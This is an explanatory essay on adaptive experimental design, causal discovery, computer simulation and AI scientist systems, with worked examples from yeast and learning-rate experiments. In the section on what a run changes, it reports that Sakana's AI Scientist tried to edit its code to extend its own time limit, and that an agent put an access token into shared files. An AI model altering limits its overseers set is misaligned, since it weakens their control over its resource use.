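Adapting can save far more when observation has already revealed part of the graph. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, consider variables in a row, each linked only to its neighbours. Influence spreads in both directions from one source variable, and the investigator knows everything except which variable is the source.

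Suppose there are 100 variables. If the experimenter fixes her list of single-variable experiments in advance, she has to randomise every second variable, 50 in all, to test every link. If she chooses each experiment using the results so far, she needs six at most. She can start by randomising a variable near the middle. Its neighbours' responses show whether it is the source and, if not, which side the source is on. She then repeats the test in the middle of the remaining stretch until she finds the source.

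Six experiments in a row take longer than 50 at once, if there are enough laboratories. Choo and Shiragur therefore also study plans with a limited number of rounds. In their example, the source is variable 42. In the first round, the investigator randomises variables 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, each in a separate experiment, and learns that the source is one of variables 41 to 49. In the second round, she needs only four more experiments, on variables 42, 44, 46 and 48. If each round takes a month, she finishes in two months with 14 experiments. Running one experiment at a time would take six months and six experiments, while running them all at once would take one month and 50 experiments. The two-round plan seems a sensible compromise for a laboratory that can run ten experiments at a time.

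This is consistent with Eberhardt and colleagues' finding that adapting can't beat N−1 experiments in the worst case. Their investigator must allow for any graph, including one with a link between every pair of variables, while Choo and Shiragur's investigator already knows that the variables form a row.

### Thinking more than one step ahead

The usual way to adapt is to pick the experiment with the highest expected information gain, look at the result, and repeat. Rainforth and colleagues point out that this is short-sighted, because an experiment may be worth doing mainly because it makes the next one more informative.

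For example, the chemist wants to know whether her new compound is an acid, and she thinks the odds are even. She has time for two tests. Her old meter gives the right answer three times in four, and its errors are independent. She also has an unlabeled box of test strips. Half of all brands turn red in acid and blue otherwise, and the rest do the opposite.

If she dips one strip in vinegar and another in the compound, she will know the answer for certain. Either strip alone gives her no information about the compound, because she needs the vinegar strip to interpret the colour of the other. One use of the meter gives her 0.19 bits, so if she looks only one step ahead, she will use the meter twice and gain about a third of a bit in total.

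Newer methods try to plan the whole series of experiments. Before the real experiments begin, researchers train a neural network on simulated ones to produce a policy, a rule that chooses the next experiment based on the results so far. According to Rainforth and colleagues, such policies have often done better than planning one experiment at a time, and they choose almost instantly. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) uses the same approach but tries to learn only the unknowns the investigator cares about.

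Cooper (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, trained a policy to choose interventions on simulated causal systems. On systems with five variables, its median error score was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a method based on expected information gain that used the same number of interventions. When two or more variables affected another, the policy learned to concentrate its interventions on the causes. The paper is a single-author preprint that relies mostly on simulations, so it is too early to say whether the advantage would hold in a laboratory.

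All these methods depend on the investigator's list of possible models. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line, where the most informative experiments are always at the two extremes. Suppose the mayor assumes that each extra hour of exercise has the same effect on sleep. She will assign some people no exercise and others ten hours a week, but nobody five. If five hours helps and ten is exhausting, the two groups may sleep equally well. She will then conclude that exercise makes no difference, and following the formula further would only add more people at zero and ten hours.

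### Typical cases

Worst-case bounds can be too pessimistic, since few real systems have a link between every pair of variables. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) instead studies random graphs, with an investigator who randomises one variable at a time and chooses each variable at random. It measures her error as the share of causal links whose direction she gets wrong.

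If every pair of variables has the same fixed chance of being linked, the expected share of errors falls towards zero as the system grows. This is partly because the mayor can learn about links she never tests directly. Suppose sleep affects mood, and she randomises neither but gives out free cinema tickets at random. If the tickets improve people's moods and leave their sleep unchanged, she can tell that mood doesn't affect sleep. In a large system with many links, she will often have randomised something that lets her make the same kind of inference.

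If each variable has only a few links regardless of the system's size, the share of errors may not fall to zero as the system grows, but it varies less from one random graph to another. Simulations with 30 to 2,000 variables showed the same trend, except in networks with a few extremely well-connected variables, where the results stayed erratic.

The proofs allow hidden common causes but rule out feedback. They assume that every intervention has effects large enough to detect and that the investigator finds the best possible ordering of the variables, which no known algorithm is guaranteed to do quickly. Even so, the results suggest that a biologist studying 2,000 genes may need fewer than the 1,999 experiments required in the worst case.

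Some recent work also drops the assumption that there are no feedback loops. If effects are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian, as in LiNGAM, observation narrows the possible graphs to a limited set, even when there are loops. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) treats these graphs as equally likely and chooses interventions adaptively to shrink the set as fast as possible.

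### Interventions that hit the wrong variable

The discussion so far has assumed that the investigator changes only what she means to change. In practice she may change other things too, like the lodger who leans on switch A while reaching for B. Researchers who use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off one gene sometimes alter others as well, and psychologists who try to change one belief or feeling usually change several.

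In *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions*, Choo, Shiragur and Uhler (2024) model interventions that may miss their targets by treating the set of variables each attempt changes as random. An attempt reveals the direction of a link between two variables only if it changes exactly one of them. If it changes the first with probability p and the second with probability q, independently, the probability that it changes exactly one is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

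Suppose an attempt to change a gene works 90% of the time and changes a neighbouring gene 20% of the time. The biologist learns the direction of the link between them if exactly one of the two changes. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, so she should expect to need about 1.4 attempts. If the neighbour changes 80% of the time instead, the chance falls to 26% and she should expect to need nearly four.

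These calculations assume that she can see which genes each attempt changed. Choo and colleagues also assume this, but admit that it often fails. They also assume that she knows the odds in advance and has already learned from observation which variables are linked.

Even then, they prove that no method can always come close to the cost of checking a correctly guessed graph. They therefore compare their method's expected cost with the highest cost of checking any graph that fits the observations. The method's cost exceeds this benchmark by a factor that grows no faster than the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of variables. For 100 variables that power is about 1,900, so the result is more informative about how costs grow than about what any laboratory would pay.

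### Costs and harms

Choo and colleagues let each action have its own price, which can change which of two equally informative experiments should come first. Suppose it costs the mayor £1,000 to randomise exercise and £4,000 to randomise sleep, because that requires a clinic. Starting with exercise has an expected cost of £1,000 + 2/3 × £4,000, or £3,667, which is £1,000 less than starting with sleep.

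Asking an expert may be cheaper still. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses information gain to choose which questions to ask experts about the links between variables, while allowing for mistakes in their answers. To compare this with an experiment, the mayor would have to express the costs of an expert's time and of an intervention in the same unit.

Harm is harder to quantify, and researchers often leave it out. Ginebra (2007) says in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that people usually choose experiments by maximising a measure of information, "setting aside experimental costs". Lindley likewise had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions.

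Expected information gain depends only on how likely each result is under each hypothesis. If the hospital swapped "lived" and "died" throughout its plans for a drug trial, the expected gain would be the same. Enrolling more patients never lowers the gain, so a hospital that cared only about this gain would enrol everyone. By the figures in the drug example, 15 more people would die for every 100 assigned to the drug instead of to no treatment.

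Rainforth and colleagues note that researchers can replace information gain with another measure of an experiment's value. The hospital could subtract a penalty from the information gain for each death it expects the trial to cause. It would then have to make the unpleasant decision of how many deaths a bit of information is worth, but leaving deaths out of the formula sets the penalty at zero. Alternatively, it could limit the expected deaths and look for the most informative trial within that limit.

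## Running code and simulations to find out

Experiments are often much easier and safer when the investigator only has to run a program. Nobody has to take a drug, and she can usually start again if a run goes wrong. But the program is not always what she wants to learn about. If an engineer wants to know whether a change to a program makes it faster, the program is the target system, and running it is an experiment on the target. If a biologist simulates a cell to find out how real cells respond to a drug, the program is a proxy system. She learns what follows from the simulation's assumptions, which may not hold in real cells.

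### When reading the code isn't enough

An engineer may need to experiment on a program even when she has all its code. The mayor had to experiment because she didn't know which functions set exercise and sleep. The engineer can see every function, but she still has to compute what they produce. Bareinboim and colleagues note that people who know the mechanisms, as they sometimes do in molecular biology or Newtonian physics, can get any causal information they like by computing it or simulating the mechanisms. They also point out that no amount of computing makes up for missing causal knowledge.

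Sometimes you can find a program's output without running it. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes a million steps, but the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same answer, 500,000,500,000.

Some questions about programs can have no general shortcut. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a checker existed. It could be used to write a contrary program, which takes the code of any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own code. If the checker's answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if it is no, the contrary program stops. When the contrary program is given its own code, it does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker is wrong.

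Questions like this are called undecidable, and running the program gives the engineer an answer only if it stops. A program that is still running after a year might stop the next day. But Turing's proof rules out only a method that works for every program, and many individual programs are easy to analyse. A real computer also has limited memory, so a program running on it without outside input must eventually stop or repeat itself, though this could take longer than the age of the universe.

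Engineers more often run code because of computational irreducibility, a term the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram used in the 1980s. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can predict its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that all change at once. A cell turns black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, that cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, with no obvious pattern. Even Rule 30's irreducibility was still a conjecture in 2019, when Wolfram offered a $10,000 prize for settling whether there is a quicker way to find the nth colour than working through about n steps.

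Training a neural network seems to be similar. Each step adjusts millions of numbers or more, based on the errors left by the previous step. Researchers can often extrapolate from small training runs to large ones, but nobody has a formula that computes the final error from the code and data. The code, data and starting point determine the result, apart from small differences in how computer chips round numbers, but the engineer still has to run the training to find out what it is.

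### Does a higher learning rate make a network worse?

The learning rate controls how far a network's internal numbers move at each step of training. Suppose an engineer joins a company and wants to know whether tripling it would raise the test error, the share of new examples that the network gets wrong. The company has logs of 200 earlier runs, with these invented results:

| | Low rate: runs | Low rate: test error | High rate: runs | High rate: test error |
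|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 20 | 16% | 80 | 14% |
| Long runs | 80 | 10% | 20 | 9% |
| All runs | 100 | 11.2% | 100 | 13% |

Overall, the error was 1.8 percentage points higher at the high rate. But when the engineers were short of time, they raised the rate to make faster progress and also stopped the training early, which increases the error at either rate. Among runs of the same length, the high rate produced less error.

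She could adjust for the length of the run, as the hospital could have adjusted for blood pressure. But the engineers may have had other reasons for choosing a rate that they didn't log. Some may have lowered the rate whenever the data looked difficult. Others may have deleted high-rate runs that failed, which would make the high rate look better than it is.

Running the experiment is safer. The researcher makes two copies of the training program that differ only in the line that sets the learning rate, and runs both for the usual long training time. She can check most of Woodward's conditions for an intervention by comparing the two files, but she also has to watch for indirect changes. For example, if the program stops automatically once the network stops improving, changing the rate will also change the length of the run.

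The result also depends on the random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, such as the network's starting point and the order of the training examples. So she runs both copies with each of five seeds.

| Seed | Error at low rate | Error at high rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 9.5% | −0.9 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 8.7% | −0.7 |
| 3 | 10.9% | 9.6% | −1.3 |
| 4 | 9.9% | 9.3% | −0.6 |
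| 5 | 10.4% | 8.9% | −1.5 |
| Average | 10.2% | 9.2% | −1.0 |

The high rate lowers the error by 1 point on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.5 points. If she had run each copy only once, with seed 2 for the low rate and seed 3 for the high rate, she would have concluded that the high rate was slightly worse.

Pairing the runs makes the comparison more precise, because a seed that is unlucky at one rate tends to be unlucky at the other. The standard error of the difference is 0.17 points. If she ignored the pairs, it would be 0.31, and she would need about three times as many runs for the same precision. In practice, changing the learning rate can make two runs diverge so much that sharing a seed helps much less, and she should still use several seeds.

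The mayor couldn't check how a particular exerciser would have slept without exercising, but the engineer can train the same network twice from the same starting point, once at each learning rate. She therefore knows that the low-rate run with seed 3 would have had an error 1.3 points lower at the high rate. She can answer a layer 3 question like this because she can set the background factors as well as the learning rate.

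Her result applies to this network, these data and these two rates. If she raised the rate another tenfold, training might fail altogether. If she tried a hundred settings and kept the one with the lowest error, part of its success would be luck, so she should test that setting on examples she hasn't used before.

### What a simulation returns

Suppose the mayor hears about this and decides to save the cost of her 200-person trial. She writes a program with a million imaginary residents who follow model A, makes them all exercise, and finds that 80% sleep well. If she had programmed model C instead, 50% would have slept well. Both figures have a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points or less, but neither is evidence about which model fits her town, because she intervened only on a program built from her own assumptions.

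Climate models contain far more knowledge than this, but the same limit applies to the parts of the climate that scientists don't understand well. In 2020, Mark Zelinka and colleagues compared 27 models and found that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.8 to 5.6 degrees Celsius, depending on the model. Much of the disagreement comes from how the models represent clouds. Rerunning the models would not show which is right, but comparing their clouds with satellite measurements might help.

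Philosophers dispute whether simulations count as experiments. Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that a computer simulation study is an experiment in an ordinary sense, because the researcher intervenes on a physical object, the programmed computer, and observes what it does. Other philosophers had suggested that laboratory experiments have an advantage because the object studied is often made of the same material as the target. Parker replied that what matters is whether the two are alike in the respects relevant to the question. Weather forecasting seems to support her view, since a computer model predicts tomorrow's rain better than a rotating tank of water would, even though the water is a real fluid like the atmosphere.

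Margaret Morrison argued the same year that some simulations can count as measurements. Physicists who measure the strength of gravity with a pendulum need a model to correct for air resistance and other disturbances, so their result also depends partly on calculation. The comparison is helpful, but a simulation can differ from the pendulum in more than the amount of calculation. The Earth's gravity acts on the pendulum, whereas a simulation that uses no data from its target has no such contact with it.

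Eric Winsberg argued that experiments and simulations differ in how researchers defend their conclusions. An experimenter who works on a proxy argues that it is the same kind of thing as the target, as when a biologist argues that mice process a drug much as people do. A researcher who runs a simulation argues that her way of building models of the target is reliable, because it is based on accepted theory and techniques that have worked before. On this view, a simulation isn't necessarily less reliable than an experiment. Emily Parke likewise argued in 2014 that experiments have no automatic advantage, because how strong an inference is depends on the case.

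In 2018, Claus Beisbart argued that simulations are not experiments. He holds that an experiment requires intervening on a system and observing its reaction. People who run simulations don't usually observe how the computer's hardware reacts. In a climate simulation, for example, they look at a graph of temperatures rather than the voltages in the chips. They don't intervene on the climate either. They also have too much control, because they have programmed how the imaginary climate will react, while in an experiment the world determines the reaction. Beisbart suggests that a simulation often models a possible experiment.

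This dispute is partly about the word, since Parker and Beisbart could agree on everything that happens in a computer room and still disagree about whether to call it an experiment. "Intervention on a proxy" describes it well enough for most purposes. But Beisbart's point about control is important. A programmer can learn something from a simulation that she hadn't worked out, but she can't learn from it that the climate breaks the rules she programmed.

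### Replacing an experiment or choosing one

A simulation can replace an experiment if researchers know the relevant mechanisms and have measured the inputs, and if the program solves the equations accurately enough. They also need evidence that the same methods have predicted the effects of similar interventions. Engineers planning a spacecraft's route to Mars can satisfy all of these conditions, so they calculate the route instead of finding it through trial launches.

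After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons laboratories relied heavily on simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. They could check the programs against data from over 1,000 earlier explosions, and they continued to run physical experiments on materials and components. The simulations therefore depended on earlier interventions, and scientists have less reason to trust the results for a design unlike any of those tested.

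A simulation can help researchers choose experiments even when they don't know an important mechanism. Suppose a chemist has 1,000 compounds, of which 10 would kill a certain bacterium. Her simulation picks out 9 of these 10, but also 99 of the 990 that don't work. If she tests only the 108 compounds it picks, 1 in 12 will work, compared with 1 in 100 if she chose at random. She avoids 892 laboratory tests and misses one good compound. She still needs to test the 108 in the laboratory, because 99 of them don't work.

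The mayor's program could similarly help her work out how many people her trial needs, but she would then have to find them.

### AI scientists that work only in software

An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several steps of research, from hypothesis to test to revision. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) separates systems that do research by computation from self-driving laboratories, which choose and run physical experiments. Systems that work only in software mostly study machine learning. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that they chose this field because its experiments usually run entirely on a computer. The system can therefore usually experiment on the target itself, as the engineer did with the learning rate.

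Lu and colleagues describe The AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with academic researchers. It uses a language model to propose ideas, search the literature for similar work, write and run code, and write a paper about the results. The original version, from *The AI Scientist* (2024), starts from a working program that a person supplies, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. It plans up to five experiments, runs them in order, and tries up to four times to repair each one that crashes.

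The next version, from *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), writes its own starting program and explores many variations in a branching search. According to Lu and colleagues, the system works in four stages: it gets a basic version working, tunes settings such as the learning rate, runs the main experiments, and then does ablations, removing or changing one component at a time to see what it contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising version to build on in the next.

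In one run, the system studied how to stop networks from relying on shortcuts. It built a set of handwritten digits in which colour was a misleading clue, much like Khanzadeh and colleagues' images, and tested whether slowing part of the learning would help. It later added photographs of faces and birds, and ended with ablations of its own method. These are all interventions, and the ablations are a sensible way to find out which part of the method matters.

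The researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine learning conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as planned. This was an achievement, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and people had picked the most promising work at each stage. The researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Common faults included naive ideas and code that didn't correctly implement the idea it was supposed to test.

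That last fault is serious because a run can fail for at least two reasons. The idea may be wrong, or the system may have programmed it badly and so never made the intended intervention. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, argue that common search methods don't distinguish between the two, so they can rank a good idea with a rough first attempt below a modest idea that has been refined more. In their system, a language model reads the records of earlier runs and tries to identify the right explanation before choosing what to pursue.

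*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti et al., 2026) describes Sakana's latest version, which has more safeguards of this kind. One agent (a language model that can use tools and act over many steps) writes down a hypothesis and a plan but cannot run anything. Another tests the hypothesis. After the search, the system compares the winning program with ablations, each of which should change only one thing, and it can repeat these comparisons with several seeds. It must also use different data to choose the winner and to do the final evaluation. The engineer had to take much the same precautions with her learning rates.

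Lange and colleagues report that the system produced an optimiser, a program for finding good settings, that did at least as well as a standard method on five of seven new control tasks with simulated robots. The runs were experiments on the optimiser, but only simulations of how it would perform with real robots. A conference also accepted a paper that people wrote with the help of an earlier version of the system. Lange and colleagues admit that fully autonomous agents still tend to make small improvements to what they already have instead of finding new ideas.

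Other researchers often can't check such claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that the code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or the records of what happened during a run for only 38%. Without the seeds, anyone who repeats an experiment and gets a different result can't easily tell whether the original result was a mistake or a lucky run.

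### Six days on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They found two research teams who had written papers that weren't yet public and gave AI agents the same questions, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers from those teams, who had spent months on the questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

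One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal numbers. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate because the data have changed. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had access to the web. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and separate funds for experiments on rented processors.

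The agents did the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Most of the colleagues Kirgis surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

The main problem was how the agents chose and interpreted their experiments. Both started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. In the project on changing data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". An engineer would be making a similar mistake if they compared two learning rates with one seed each and gave up on the better one.

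Both agents had the time and money to do better, and spent less than half of their $3,000. They also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of running a stronger test. In the personality project, however, the agent compared its method with a rival method using the same amount of training, and gave up its main claim when the comparison went against it. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better.

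To check whether the software around the model was to blame, they repeated the project on changing data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test one properly. It found real data that had changed over time, but it too failed to produce a new contribution.

Two questions and a handful of runs are too few to show what such agents can do in general. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some. Still, the reviewers objected mostly to basic matters of experimental design, and the agents' own AI reviewers had noticed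 many of the same faults. The results suggest that being able to run almost any experiment doesn't help an agent much if it chooses weak ones and stops too early.

### What else a run changes

Even a program that only answers a question changes things outside it, because it uses electricity and processor time that somebody has to pay for and other people may be waiting for. Lu and colleagues limited each experiment to one or two hours, depending on the version of their system, *The AI Scientist*. Such limits work only if the program can't change them. The 2024 paper on the system reports that when experiments ran too long, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend its time limit.

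Runs also create, change and delete files. In another case from the same paper, the system saved a copy of its network after every step of training and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In one run that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agent put an access token, which works like a password, into the project's shared files. As a precaution, researchers often run the code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and machines a program can reach. They can delete the sandbox and start again.

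Deleting a sandbox doesn't undo what a program has already done outside it. A program that downloads data or sends a message makes another computer respond, and may leave a record on that computer. Kirgis and colleagues' agents submitted drafts to outside reviewing services over the web and collected some of the reviews by email. Their instructions included this, but restoring the agents' computers to an earlier state would not have taken back the drafts.

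Online tests are usually meant to measure a program's effect on people. A company shows different users different versions of a page and compares what they do. Most of these tests are trivial, but for a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in the feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether their own posts would change. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words themselves. Nobody had asked the users whether they wanted to take part, and the results caused an outcry when the researchers published them in 2014. A sandbox would not have helped, because the researchers were studying the users themselves. Testing the change on simulated users would have harmed nobody, but it would only have shown how the programmers already assumed people react.

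## AI systems that run physical experiments

Some experiments only require running a training program, but testing whether an amino acid protects yeast from a poison requires growing yeast. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with being the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. Newer systems also choose the experiments and interpret the results.

AI systems that run physical experiments usually work in a loop. The system starts from a question, proposes hypotheses, chooses an experiment and writes instructions for robots to carry out. Instruments measure what happens, and the system then revises its hypotheses and chooses the next experiment. People usually help at several of these stages.

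AI systems that run physical experiments can have different aims, which reports about them often mix up. A baker, for example, might want to find the recipe that makes dough rise fastest, and for that she only has to measure how fast each dough rises. She might want to follow a known recipe correctly, and for that she has to avoid mistakes. Or she might want to find out why yesterday's dough didn't rise, and for that she needs an experiment in which the possible explanations predict different results. If she suspects either old yeast or too much salt, she should try fresh yeast with the same amount of salt. If she changed both and the dough rose, she wouldn't know which change had fixed it.

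### Adam and Eve

King and colleagues built a robot called Adam to find out what yeast genes do. Biologists knew that yeast must contain certain enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, but didn't know which genes produced them. If yeast needs a gene to make some nutrient, a strain without that gene should grow poorly, and adding the nutrient should improve its growth. If the gene does something else, the nutrient should have no such effect.

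Adam stored its hypotheses as logical statements, each with a probability. It chose experiments that would tell them apart, ran them with laboratory robots and updated the probabilities. In 2009 the team reported confirming Adam's conclusions by hand. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Adam was choosing between explanations, though only for a narrow kind of question.

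King's next robot, Eve, tested compounds to find potential drugs. It used the results of each round to choose which compounds to test next, so it was mostly searching for good compounds, like the baker looking for the fastest recipe.

### From 60,000 facts to eight experiments

Eve now runs experiments for a newer system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The university announced the system in September in a press release, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

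People chose baker's yeast as the subject and limited the system to things the laboratory could change and measure. They collected about 60,000 facts from public databases, including many about strains that lack one gene. Software searched these facts and found 735 patterns, each written as a short logic program. One pattern describes strains that are less resistant to lithium than normal yeast.

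The software then compared the patterns with data from an earlier study that had measured the amino acids in 4,678 strains, each missing one gene. Many patterns matched the same strains, and 390 remained after the software removed duplicates. It estimated whether the strains matching each pattern had more or less of each amino acid than other strains, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. For example, strains sensitive to lithium tended to contain less arginine, so adding arginine might help yeast survive lithium.

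The databases couldn't establish whether arginine affects yeast's resistance to lithium. Deleting a gene is an intervention, so the data show what happens when yeast loses that gene. But the link between arginine levels and lithium resistance is only a correlation across strains. A missing gene might lower a strain's arginine and separately reduce its resistance to lithium, which would make the gene a confounder. Testing whether the link is causal requires adding arginine to ordinary yeast.

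The system prioritized the hypotheses with the strongest correlations for each amino acid. This rule is simple, but the strongest correlation isn't always the most informative one to test. Adam chose its experiments in a more sophisticated way. Brunnsåker and colleagues say a larger version of their system would have to choose experiments by their information gain.

Each experiment did include a check against one rival explanation, that yeast might respond to any extra amino acid. To test this, the system also chose a negative control, a second amino acid that had shown no correlation with the trait. If both had the same effect, the effect wasn't specific to the first.

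### Turning a hypothesis into a plate of yeast

The next stages used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. One agent explained the hypothesis and wrote several versions of an experimental plan. A second agent picked the best version, and a person reviewed it for safety. A third agent converted the plan into a structured file that software could read. The system then checked the file against the original hypothesis. If the file failed the check, the agent tried again, up to three times.

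These checks matter because a language model can write a sensible-looking plan that tests the wrong thing. When the researchers tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, the models sometimes confused an increase with a decrease or misunderstood how the conditions overlapped. The reported experiments therefore tested simpler hypotheses, each about one nutrient and one source of stress.

Other software then assigned each mixture to a well in a plastic plate, and a robot filled the wells. The yeast grew for 20 hours while an instrument measured how cloudy each well became, since more yeast makes the liquid cloudier. Robots then killed the cells in cold methanol and extracted their contents for a mass spectrometer, which identifies chemicals partly by their mass. The system ran the samples through the spectrometer in random order so that gradual drift in the machine wouldn't look like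 an effect of the treatment.

People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples. They also moved files between computers that weren't connected and sometimes carried plates between machines. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that the system needed no intellectual input from people beyond setting its scope and limits. That seems overstated, because people also decided how the system would rank hypotheses and analyse the results.

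Physical experiments can fail in ways that a simulation wouldn't, such as when a robot puts too little liquid in a well. The software therefore discarded samples that were too small to measure and wells whose growth differed too much from the others. This removes many mistakes, though it could also remove real but unexpected results.

### What the yeast experiments found

The team ran eight new experiments. "More harm" in the table means that the added nutrient made the stress worse for the yeast.

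| Nutrient added | Source of stress | Prediction | Result | Different from the control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | More harm | More harm | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | More harm | More harm | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | More harm | Less harm | No |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Less harm | More harm | No |
| Lysine | Very concentrated sugar | More harm | Less harm | Yes |
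| Arginine | Lithium | Less harm | No clear effect | No |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Less harm | No clear effect | No |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Less harm | Less harm | Yes |

The last prediction came from the system's own earlier results. Of the seven predictions that came from the databases, two were right about the direction of the effect and three were wrong. The experiments testing the remaining two were inconclusive. Seven experiments are too few to estimate a success rate, but nobody should treat the other 1,900 or so hypotheses as findings.

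Some of the wrong predictions were still informative. Lysine protected yeast from concentrated sugar, although the system had predicted the opposite, and its effect was stronger than the control's. Biologists already knew that this stress makes yeast turn down genes related to lysine, but had little direct evidence of how the two affect each other.

Arginine and caffeine gave the clearest success. Caffeine alone cut yeast growth by 53%. Arginine alone had little effect, but each extra millimole per litre cut the growth of caffeine-treated yeast by about 19%, beyond what the two would do independently. At 5 millimoles per litre, that compounds to about 65%. Alanine, the control, also made caffeine more harmful, by 32% at the same concentration, so part of arginine's effect may not be specific to arginine.

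According to the paper's summary, this was the only pair for which both the amount of the nutrient inside the cells and the yeast's resistance changed as predicted. Glutamate made spermine more harmful, as the system had predicted, but the amount of glutamate inside the cells didn't rise. The researchers suspect that the cells turned it into something else, which then affected their resistance. The intervention changed the amount of glutamate in the liquid, but the hypothesis was about the amount in the cells. Without the mass spectrometer, the researchers might have counted the glutamate result as a complete success.

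The growth measurements also don't explain why arginine makes caffeine more harmful. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that both act on TORC1, a group of proteins that controls growth. This is plausible because caffeine inhibits TORC1 and arginine is closely connected with its activity, but they didn't test it. A first test could replace caffeine with rapamycin, a drug that inhibits TORC1. If arginine made rapamycin more harmful too, their explanation would be more likely. Otherwise, it would be worth considering another explanation.

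### Revising the hypothesis

After the formic acid experiment, the system searched the chemical measurements for substances associated with better growth. It chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked substance that the laboratory had in stock. In a new experiment, each millimole per litre of aminoadipate raised growth under formic acid by about 7% relative to what the separate effects of the two substances would predict.

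Here the loop led from an experiment to a new hypothesis and then to another experiment. But calling the result a "rescue" is slightly misleading, because aminoadipate is also very toxic to yeast. Suppose each substance alone leaves 20% of normal growth. If their effects were independent, the two together would leave 20% of 20%, or 4%. If the yeast reached 8%, that would count as a protective effect in the analysis, even though the yeast grew less than with formic acid alone. The researchers warn that something like this may have influenced their result, since a poison can't do much more damage to cells that have nearly stopped growing.

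The system also stores failed predictions, which has already made one experiment unnecessary. A ninth hypothesis was that proline makes yeast less resistant to formic acid. Proline had been the control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the data already existed, and they showed no such effect.

The Chalmers system produced findings that couldn't have come from its databases, including which correlations still held when somebody added the nutrient. These discoveries were small and mostly about whether one substance changes the effect of another. Explaining the changes will take further experiments.

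### 36,000 recipes for a glowing protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks wanted to make a protein more cheaply using cell-free protein synthesis, which combines DNA with other chemicals and the contents of broken-up bacteria. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the mixtures and Ginkgo's robots tested them. The protein glows green, so an instrument could estimate the yield from its brightness.

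GPT-5 designed the first mixtures without seeing any results. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each. After each round, GPT-5 received the yields and designed more plates. Over six rounds in six months, it designed 480 plates with 29,527 different recipes. With further plates, the whole project tested about 36,000 recipes.

The best recipe produced the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set that record, called the result "a pretty big deal", according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

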